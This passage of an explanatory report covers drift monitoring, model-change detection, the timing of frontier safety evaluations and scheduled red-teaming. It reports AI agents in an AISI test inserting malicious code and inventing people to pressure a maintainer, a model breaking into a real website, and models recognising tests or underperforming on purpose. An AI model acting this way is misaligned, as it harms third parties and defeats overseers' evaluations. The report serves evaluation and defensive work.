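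The obvious correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, so that each of 30 daily tests has a level of 0.17%. A lender that plans to monitor indefinitely has to use smaller and smaller shares. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine, each day's share is inversely proportional to the square of the day number, which leaves 0.003% for day 30, when only a very large change would set off an alarm.

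### Tests that allow continuous checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a sequential test, which is designed to stay valid when results are checked repeatedly. It does not flag harmless drift, because it tracks the model's error rather than the mix of applicants. The test has five steps.

1. Choose a measure of error between 0 and 1, a tolerance (how much worse the model may get before anyone should act) and an acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, such as 5%.
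2. On a sample with known outcomes from before deployment, calculate the error and an upper bound for it. This allows for the possibility that the sample was lucky.
3. After deployment, each time a new outcome arrives, update the average error so far.
4. Calculate a lower bound for that average, using a formula that holds at every point in time at once.
5. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 2 plus the tolerance. Otherwise wait for the next outcome.

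If the error never rises by more than the tolerance, this rule has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm, however often the lender checks.

One way to build the bound in step 4 is to treat the test as a bet. Suppose the lender predicted a 10% default rate and tolerates 12%. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is above 12%. Each default multiplies the stake by 1.25, and each repayment multiplies it by 0.966. If the true rate is 12%, the bet is fair, because 0.12 × 1.25 + 0.88 × 0.966 ≈ 1. The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how long the gambler plays. The lender can therefore check the stake after every loan and raise an alarm if it reaches $20. If a recession has pushed the default rate to 15%, the stake tends to grow and reaches $20 after roughly 750 to 800 loans. At 100 loans a month, that takes about eight months,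 plus the wait to learn whether each loan is repaid.

The guarantee assumes that outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for borrowers who might all lose their jobs in the same recession. The rule also tracks the average since deployment, so a long good period hides a recent bad one. If 1,000 loans default at 10% and the rate then jumps to 15%, it takes another 667 loans to bring the true average up to 12%. To catch a recent change sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and acting on whichever alarms first, but this makes the guarantee much weaker. At the 5% level, the average wait for a false alarm is guaranteed only to be at least 20 observations, so the lender would need a far stricter level.

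Outcomes are often expensive to obtain as well as late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cases where a person can check only a few answers. A second model labels the rest, and the few human labels are used to correct for its errors, so the limit on false alarms still holds. In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions that became harder after step 200, and its average error passed the tolerance at step 280. The original test raised an alarm at about step 530. The new test, using one human label and 15 machine labels per step, raised one at about step 500, and as early as step 450 with better labelling models.

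The gain is useful but modest, and the method still needs some true outcomes at every step. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a test that needs no true outcomes. Zhang and colleagues object that such tests rely on hard-to-verify assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Those assumptions fail for the loan model in a recession.

### Asking the support agent the same questions again

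For the support agent, the shop can find out much sooner whether an answer was right, because staff can read the conversation and decide. The simplest way to look for drift is to run a fixed set of requests through the agent on a schedule and compare the new answers with the old ones. Because the requests stay the same, a change in the customers cannot explain a difference in the answers. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026), a consultancy's advice to technology executives, recommends a version of this for any AI that affects prices, comparing the financial outputs for identical customer profiles from week to week.

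The shop should compare the answers request by request. Suppose the agent got 970 of the 1,000 requests right in January and 955 after the supplier's change in March. Comparing only the totals gives a p-value of about 8%, which many people would dismiss as chance. But suppose 20 requests went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right. A paired test uses only these 25 requests, because the other 975 don't show whether the agent got better or worse. If nothing had really changed, each of the 25 would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would be only 0.4%.

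### Testing whether the supplier has changed the model

A paired comparison shows a change only if the change affects the shop's own requests. A more general test can show whether the model behind the interface has changed at all. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the current form of the problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as the service today and last month, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same model.

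Language models vary their wording, so exact matches are rare even when nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). They then calculate

average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

If both sets come from the same model, the result is close to zero. If the model has changed, the answers within each set resemble each other more than they resemble answers in the other set, and the result is positive. To find out how large a result could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the result each time.

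With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations tried, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included compressing the model to save money and adding a hidden watermark to its text. A harder version of the test always detected a swap to a model from another family, but detected a swap between two Llama models only about 75% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the models Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

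A check that costs a dollar becomes expensive when run hourly. For their hourly monitoring, which found the 37 suspected changes described earlier, Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, the numbers a model computes for each possible next token before it picks one. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over several requests. Training a model on a single extra example can shift them enough to detect. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

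*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. Even when the model is set to always pick its most likely token, it gives each of the two about half the time on such a prompt. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives only one of them. Three answers to one prompt are not enough to detect this, because an unchanged model gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. With three answers to each of five prompts, an unchanged model does this on all five only about once in a thousand checks.

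Both papers measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC differs from the detection rate, which depends on the score the tester chooses as the threshold for an alarm. The costs below are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The two papers used different models and alterations, so only figures from the same year are strictly comparable.

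| Method | Cost per year | AUC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in algebra | $332 | 0.88 | 2025 |
| Model equality test | $146 | 0.67 | 2025 |
| Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 | 2025 |
| Model equality test, without random sampling | $67 | 0.88 | 2026 |
| Tied prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 | 2026 |

The equality test does worse here than in the original study partly because many of the alterations were much smaller. A company that only wants to know whether its supplier has swapped the whole model may not need a more sensitive test.

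The tied-prompt method found 8 lasting changes among 53 commercial services in 23 days, or 2.4 per service per year. The rate in the earlier study was 0.86, but that study followed different services. The host's public log confirmed one of the changes, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Such confirmation is rare. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

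All these tests work only if the supplier treats test prompts like any others, but a supplier could recognise them and send them to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed to be harder to spot, but the tester has to run a genuine copy of the model for comparison, so the test can't be used on models whose weights are private. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the equality test on services that resell access to well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify that the reseller is supplying the real model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Stronger proof has to come from the hardware that runs the model, which requires the supplier's cooperation.

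### Three faults at Anthropic

A service can also get worse while the model stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models, none of which involved a new model.

The first began on 5 August, when the company's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Users were affected unevenly, because someone whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected.

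The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The third came from new code for choosing the next token. This code exposed an older compiler bug that sometimes made the model drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

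Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month and deployed its first fixes between 2 and 4 September, so the first fault lasted about 30 days. Its usual checks, which included standard tests, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, missed all three faults. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer could still pass. The evaluations were noisy, which made a small decline hard to see. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

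The first fault was hard to detect partly because it misdirected only 0.8% of requests. A run of 1,000 test requests would include about eight misdirected ones, and if half of those still produced a correct answer, the score would fall by 0.4 percentage points, which few evaluations are precise enough to detect. A daily tied-prompt check of 15 requests would have had only an 11% chance each day of sending even one to a wrong server. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

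### When the grader drifts

Suppose the shop uses another language model to grade the agent's conversations because its staff cannot read them all. The grader also runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier can change it without notice. If the average grade falls, either the agent has got worse or the grader has become stricter. If the shop guesses wrong, it might withdraw a working agent or ignore a real fault.

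*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes drift in the agent from drift in the grader by using a set of old conversations that people have already scored. The current grader rescores them from time to time, mixed in with its normal work. Because the conversations and the human scores are fixed, any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones comes from the grader. Li runs one sequential test on the agent's grades and another on this gap. If the gap test raises an alarm before the grades test, or within a set number of conversations after it, the method attributes the drift to the grader. Otherwise, it attributes the drift to the agent.

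Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers from two public datasets, with a real change to the grader at answer 300. In one trial, a newer model from the same company replaced the grader and scored most criteria 0.02 to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. On one dataset, the method detected this change in all 60 runs when it had 200 human-scored examples and rescored one after every five answers. With 50 examples and one rescoring in every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 runs. The shop would therefore need about 200 human-scored conversations. Even with that many, the alarm typically came about 500 answers after the change.

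A stricter grader is more dangerous because its lower scores look like a decline in the agent's performance. Li kept the same grading model but told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. On the harder of the two datasets, the method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the agent in 29 of 120 runs when it waited 50 answers for the second alarm, and in 10 of 120 when it waited 300. Waiting longer makes the verdict more reliable but delays it.

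Li also ran two older methods on the same scores. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A method related to CUSUM, with its limit set beforehand, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the more lenient grader in only 8% of runs.

Human scores also go out of date. After the shop shortened its return period in June, some refunds that its staff had marked as correct were wrong under the new policy. A grader that applied this policy properly would disagree with the old scores, and the shop would mistake the disagreement for drift in the grader. The shop has to rescore the affected conversations whenever its policy changes.

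### Harmless alarms and missed failures

Each of these methods can raise an alarm over something harmless and stay silent about something serious.

| Method | Harmless change that can set it off | Harmful change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | More applicants of a kind the model assesses well | The same kinds of applicant default more often |
| CUSUM on defaults | An unlucky run of months | Errors in two groups that cancel out in the total |
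| Sequential test on average error | Few, if the tolerance is right | A recent decline after a long good period |
| Fixed set of requests | A different but equally good answer | A failure on a kind of request that is not in the set |
| Tests for a changed model | New hardware or a minor update | A new tool, or a fault that affects few requests |
| Human-scored conversations | A policy change that makes the scores outdated | Grading errors on new kinds of conversation |

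Large samples and sensitive tests make alarms over harmless changes more likely. Tests for whether a model has changed can detect a single step of extra training, which no customer would notice. How severe a change looks is also a poor guide to how much damage it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit to one side consistently did serious damage, though to a person it looks like the mildest. It therefore makes sense to treat an alarm from a sensitive test as a reason to measure the model's error, and to decide in advance how much extra error is acceptable.

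The second problem is harder to solve. Suppose the trick from the web forum makes the support agent pay twice on one request in 1,000, raising its error rate from 3.0% to 3.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the shop would have to check about 460,000 requests before the change and as many after it. The January test set would never show the increase, because nobody knew the trick in January.

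Splitting the data helps when the failures are concentrated. In one of Li's experiments, the answers got worse on one criterion within one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected this, but one that pooled all topics never did, whatever share of the answers it sent to the better grader. But the dataset had five criteria and six topics, so there were 30 series to watch. If each were tested at the 5% level and the series were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would again be 79%. Li avoids this by requiring much stronger evidence from each series, which delays the alarm.

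A tester can also look at the worst cases separately from the average. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measures how far a hosted model departs from its reference. It reports both an average and an extreme value, and the same services can rank differently on each. Its results suggest that the extremes may matter more in long tasks, where one bad step can ruin everything after it.

The shop can protect itself most easily by counting serious failures directly. No order should be refunded twice, so a single case is enough to raise an alarm, without any statistics. Anthropic did something similar after its second fault, when it added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. This method only catches kinds of failure the company has already thought of.

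## When safety evaluations have to be run again

A drift test can show that a system has changed, but developers need a safety evaluation to find out whether it is still safe. A thorough evaluation can take weeks of skilled work, so they can't repeat it every night. They also can't wait for a drift alarm before repeating it, because attackers can find better ways to misuse a model that hasn't changed.

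### The parts of a safety evaluation

For example, a developer may want to know whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack. Testers first describe the threat, such as a small criminal group attacking a well-defended company. They write tasks that stand in for it, such as breaking into a practice network, and try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. Then they score the results and compare the score with a threshold they set beforehand.

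Elicitation takes the most effort. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a model at its most powerful settings, in a version that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, it should also try fine-tuning the model for the task, since attackers could do the same. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may find a better method later.

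Testers can also miss methods that already exist. In an October 2024 entry on its page of safety policy updates (2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or generating several answers and keeping the best. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but more testing can change a verdict. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger thresholds. After additional evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that the model did reach that level.

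Each part of an evaluation can go out of date separately, and some are much cheaper to renew than others.

| Part | Example | What makes it out of date | What the testers must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A small group attacks a well-defended company | Attackers change their targets or methods | Possibly everything |
| Tasks | Break into practice networks | Models have seen the tasks or can solve all of them | Write new tasks and run them |
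| Elicitation | Best tools, no refusals, many attempts | Better scaffolding, further training, more computing power per answer | Run the old tasks again |
| Scoring | Count the steps completed in each network | The grader changes or has a fault | Rescore the stored answers |
| Threshold | Complete 5 of 10 networks | The developer redefines the dangerous level | Judge the old scores again |

Thresholds can change within months. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic reworded or revised its threshold for automated AI research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once. A model that was below the old threshold is not necessarily below the new one, but the developer may be able to check this using scores it already has.

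A threshold can also shift without anyone rewriting it. If testers measure how much a model helps compared with the tools people already have, each new model will look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and a long series of small increases might never reach the threshold. OpenAI avoids this in its biological threshold by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021.

### Dates and triggers

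The simplest rule is to retest on fixed dates. An outsider can easily check whether a developer kept to the schedule, and nobody has to notice a problem to trigger a test. But a shop that retested its support agent every January and July would not discover a change its supplier made in March until July, and it would not test against a double-refund trick that appeared in November until January.

Triggers respond faster, and the oldest one for frontier models is training compute. Developers usually count "effective compute", which combines the computing power used with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), computing power grows threefold in a year and efficiency also improves threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If a developer tests at every fourfold increase, the time between tests is then

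ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years,

or about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the developer would have to test every 3.8 months. A compute trigger therefore speeds up with the field, which a date does not.

Compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed since its main training run, because a relatively small amount of further training can add a lot of ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests for every frontier model the company plans to release, but requires them for smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is somewhat circular, because the company has to test an update to find out whether it needs testing. Running a quick automated test on every update, and the full evaluation only on those that score unusually well, can solve most of this problem.

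Other changes, most obviously new tools, make a system more dangerous without altering the model. More computing power per answer, or more attempts, can have a similar effect. If a model finds a way into a network on 1% of its attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no break-in, while an attacker who pays for 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. When a model becomes cheaper to run, it makes sense to check whether the tester's number of attempts is still realistic.

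Wider access can also be a reason to retest. A developer might release a model to a few hundred vetted security researchers on the grounds that they won't misuse it, but that argument no longer holds once anyone can sign up. Under OpenAI's framework, letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights can require new tests. Incidents are the last common trigger, and should include those at other companies, since models of similar ability often fail in similar ways.

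In practice, a developer needs both a fixed date, which sets the longest permissible gap between evaluations, and triggers that require one sooner. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists the timing and frequency of tests among the elements the policies share, with tests during training, before release and after release.

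### How Anthropic's interval changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, set an interval of three months between evaluations. A year later, Anthropic's review found that the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests, and that the short interval had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and improving their methods.

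The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from further training. Anthropic had missed the earlier three-month deadline before doubling it, which invites suspicion. But the missing elicitation techniques support its explanation, because a rushed test that underestimates a model is arguably worse than a careful one three months later.

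The same revision dropped the first version's sixfold buffer, which may have mattered more. The buffer meant that a model should pass only if it would still be safe with six times the effective compute. Since tests were due at every fourfold increase, a model that passed would be tested again before it could become dangerous. Anthropic gave up the buffer because nobody could yet predict its size with confidence. Without one, a developer can state how long it waits between tests but can't tell whether that is short enough.

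Version 3.0, of February 2026, rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and why it considers the risks justified. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, sets three timing rules:

- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.
- When it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose main risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.
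- When it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any it has analysed, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

The first rule governs reports, and the policy no longer sets an interval for the tests behind them. A report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy does not limit how old those results can be. The report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the published information can be seven months old by the time the next report appears. The 30-day rule is stricter, but the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the model, which could be well after staff begin using it.

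Anthropic has also changed what it must do after a bad result. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its competitors can show strong safety measures. Otherwise it may still pause, but a Risk Report that finds high risk does not oblige it to.

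### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties testing to releases and sets no dates. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models, with much the same exceptions as the Code.

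However, one of OpenAI's exceptions is broader than the Code's. OpenAI needs no update if the model's "capabilities have not materially changed", whereas the Code also requires that its tendencies have not changed. A model that became more deceptive without becoming more capable could therefore be exempt under OpenAI's wording. OpenAI also adopts the Code's rule on early updates, but this depends on someone noticing that an update is needed. Its promise of lighter tests between updates is also weak, because it says only that it "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model.

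OpenAI's rules are likely to change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. OpenAI argued in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That would move the trigger from release to training, where a dangerous ability first appears.

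Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, based the timing of repeat evaluations on both compute and time, much as Anthropic's early policy did. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It has since revised the framework.

### Whether six months is short enough

AI progress in 2026 has been much faster than when Anthropic chose six months. In November, METR calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If other developers' models are improving at a similar rate, the 30 days in Anthropic's rule for internal models now cover about as much of this progress as seven months did before.

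Scores on some tests have also risen quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

Neither figure measures danger, and both mostly reflect new models, which developers test at release anyway. They are therefore a stronger reason to test models during training and before internal use than to test released models more often. A developer that tested only every six months could train a model, use it for research and replace it before the next test.

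The threat can change even when a released model stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent models with freely available weights did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer might accept a model's hacking ability because the developer's filters and account checks stop criminals from using it. Within one six-month testing interval, criminals may be able to download a similar model without those protections and use it together with the developer's model.

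Six months is therefore a defensible upper limit between safety evaluations for a released model that has not changed, provided the developer also watches for new attack methods. For a model in training or internal use, six months is too long if it is the only rule.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the shop runs 300 test requests and the agent never pays a wrongful refund. The true rate of wrongful refunds could still be above zero. If it is p, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

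(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. If the agent handles 100,000 requests a year, that result doesn't rule out 1,000 wrongful refunds a year. To show that the rate is below its limit of 5 in 1,000, the shop would need 600 clean runs. If one run failed, it would need about 950 runs in total.

The runs also have to be independent. If the shop sends 30 different requests ten times each, and the agent answers each request nearly the same way every time, the shop has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%. Repeating the same requests shows how consistent the agent is but reveals little about how it handles other kinds of requests.

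The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that evaluations can support statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but that it is unclear how far their results carry over to other contexts. Suppose the shop's 300 test requests include no gift cards, and the agent handles all of them correctly. In November, 10% of real requests involve gift cards, and the agent gets 30% of those wrong. Its real failure rate is then 3%, three times the upper bound from the test, and testing another 3,000 requests like January's would not reveal it.

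Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their requests. Once someone finds a wording that always produces a double refund, anyone who learns it can get one, however rare the wording is among ordinary customers. A failure rate measured on random requests helps estimate how often accidents will happen, but it is of very little use for estimating how often attacks will succeed.

The asymmetry is even greater for dangerous capabilities. One successful break-in proves that a model can breach a network, but 300 failed attempts only bound its success rate on that network, with those tools and that amount of effort.

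### How repetition wears out a test

A test becomes less informative the more often a developer uses it, partly because the questions or their solutions can leak. A developer may publish them, or a transcript may end up in the data used to train a later model. Testing a rented model also sends every test request to the model's supplier, so even a private test is only as private as the supplier's data policy allows.

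Developers also tune their systems to the test, sometimes without meaning to. If the shop's engineers correct the 30 requests that the agent got wrong in January, the next score on the same 1,000 requests could be 100%, while new requests still go wrong nearly as often as before. Repeated attempts can have the same effect without any tuning. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on 300 fresh runs per version. The chance that at least one version comes out clean is

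1 − (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the developer then releases that version and reports only its result, the 3/n bound is badly misleading.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave better than usual, or hide an ability. Anthropic's policy warns that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. The effect on the bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a model recognises a share r of the test cases and always behaves well in those, only the remaining cases provide any evidence, and the bound becomes

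3 / ((1 − r) × n).

If the model recognises 80% of 300 cases as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate after a clean result rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises all of them, a clean result shows nothing about how it behaves outside tests. Nobody knows what share of cases a model recognises. It may write in its reasoning that a situation looks artificial, but it can also recognise a test without writing that down.

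Models can also mistake a real system for part of a test. OpenAI described a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside evaluator, in which the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The test environment was accidentally connected to the internet, and the model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation.

Some tests become useless because models improve. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built. Once models can finish a test, it no longer distinguishes a model that barely succeeds from one that could do far more.

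Testers usually protect a test by keeping some questions private and writing new ones regularly. If they write the new questions in the same way as the old ones, they can also compare scores to check whether the old ones are still reliable. If the agent gets 99% of 1,000 old questions right but only 97% of 1,000 new ones, the probability of so large a gap by chance is about 0.1%, so the old set has probably leaked or the engineers have tuned the agent to it. However, the new questions may just be harder. Testers can check this by giving both sets to a system that has had no chance to see either.

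Reading transcripts helps evaluators catch problems that scores don't show, such as a model finding the answer online or seeming to suspect a test. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. For models that deliberately underperform, OpenAI's 2025 framework proposes either an elicitation method that overcomes this or a cautious estimate of what the model could have scored.

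### When AISI stopped testing

In July 2026, a routine test at AISI became dangerous. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing an old practice network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to test their full capabilities. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

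In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI could not establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

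The incident also shows that a test can leak while it is running. One agent left public messages telling others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs therefore lacked the independence that the 3/n bound requires.

AISI had judged the risk of allowing internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An organisation that retests its models should therefore review the safety of the test environment as well, preferably before each new model enters it. Some task instructions were also faulty and led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the rule-breaking, but the agent sometimes broke the rules even with correct instructions.

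AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed its evaluation design, and could resume most of its work. Irregular also paused its evaluations after its models reached the real website.

AISI's pause lasted about two months, a third of a six-month testing interval. A developer relying on those tests would have had to either run a dangerous test on time or use an old result for longer than planned. A testing policy should settle this choice in advance, since a developer under pressure to release will be tempted to keep treating the old result as valid. The policy could require the developer to restrict the system until the test can run, for example by withholding a new tool or limiting access to vetted users. For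 the support agent, the shop could send every refund above a small amount to a human.

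## Red-teaming on a schedule

Red-teaming can find dangers that the writers of a safety evaluation left out. An organisation can schedule it like any other test, but the result depends heavily on how long the attackers keep trying.

### One round, from scope to retest

Suppose the shop holds a round in September, just after it gives the support agent the tool for looking up addresses.

1. Choose what to protect, and from whom. The shop wants to protect its money and its customers' addresses. It assumes that attackers can chat with the agent and write text that the agent reads, but don't have a staff password.
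2. Set up a copy of the agent that cannot pay out real money, and restore it to the same starting state before each attempt.
3. Replay the attacks that worked in earlier rounds.
4. Search for new attacks, using programs for volume and people for attacks that take several steps or depend on context.
5. Confirm each success and rate its severity.
6. Fix the weaknesses, starting with the most severe.
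7. Retest, to check that each fix works and has not broken anything else.
8. Add each successful attack to a permanent set, which every later version of the agent has to pass before release.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar sequence. For high-risk systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, advises testers to record what the attackers could do, which tools they had, how far they could deceive staff and what counted as success. Without those details, nobody can repeat the round or judge how much a clean result means.

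The starting state in step 2 matters because an attack can change stored data and so affect the next attempt. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) resets each application between runs for this reason. It also checks what the agent did, because the agent's own statements are poor evidence. An agent may tell a tester it has paid a refund twice without ever having used the refund tool, or politely refuse when it has already paid. The shop should therefore check the payment records.

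For the severity rating in step 5, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, offer a formula. CART is an automated red-teaming system from Microsoft Research, and its default score is

0.35 × severity + 0.25 × reach + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence),

where the first three ratings run from 1 to 5 and confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose a tester finds a reliable way to get a double refund and rates it 3 for severity, 4 for reach, 5 for reproducibility and 1 for confidence. It scores 4.05. A trick that reveals customers' addresses but rarely works might get 5, 4, 1 and 1, for a score of 3.95. The shop would then fix the refund first, although an attacker who wants addresses can simply repeat the trick until it works. The weights are adjustable, and a lower one for reproducibility makes sense wherever attempts cost almost nothing.

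The retest in step 7 needs several tries per attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many successful attacks failed when rerun on the same models. If an attack works half the time, it has a 50% chance of failing a single retest even if the fix did nothing, but only a 3% chance of failing five in a row. Testers should also reword the attack, because a fix that blocks only the original wording would pass all five retests.

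### Old attacks and new ones

Replaying old attacks finds regressions, which are fixed weaknesses that have come back. If the shop blocked an attack in January and it works again after the supplier's change in March, the change probably undid the fix. But the permanent set contains only attacks that somebody has already found, so it could not have revealed the double-refund trick in advance.

Zhang and colleagues compared fixed test cases with CART, an adaptive search. They sent the fixed cases to a model unchanged. CART started with cases from the same collection, and one model rewrote them based on earlier results while another judged the answers. For every model with a baseline, CART found a higher share of failures, and the failures were more serious on average.

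CART chooses what to test next by a method called Thompson sampling. For each category of risk, it draws a random number from a distribution based on the results so far,

θ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

where n is the number of tests and f the number of failures, and it then tests the category with the highest draw. A category with 6 failures in 20 tests usually draws a number near 0.3, and one with no failures in 20 usually draws one below 0.1. An untested category is equally likely to draw anything from 0 to 1, so it gets a chance too. The search therefore spends most of its effort where the model is weak without abandoning the rest.

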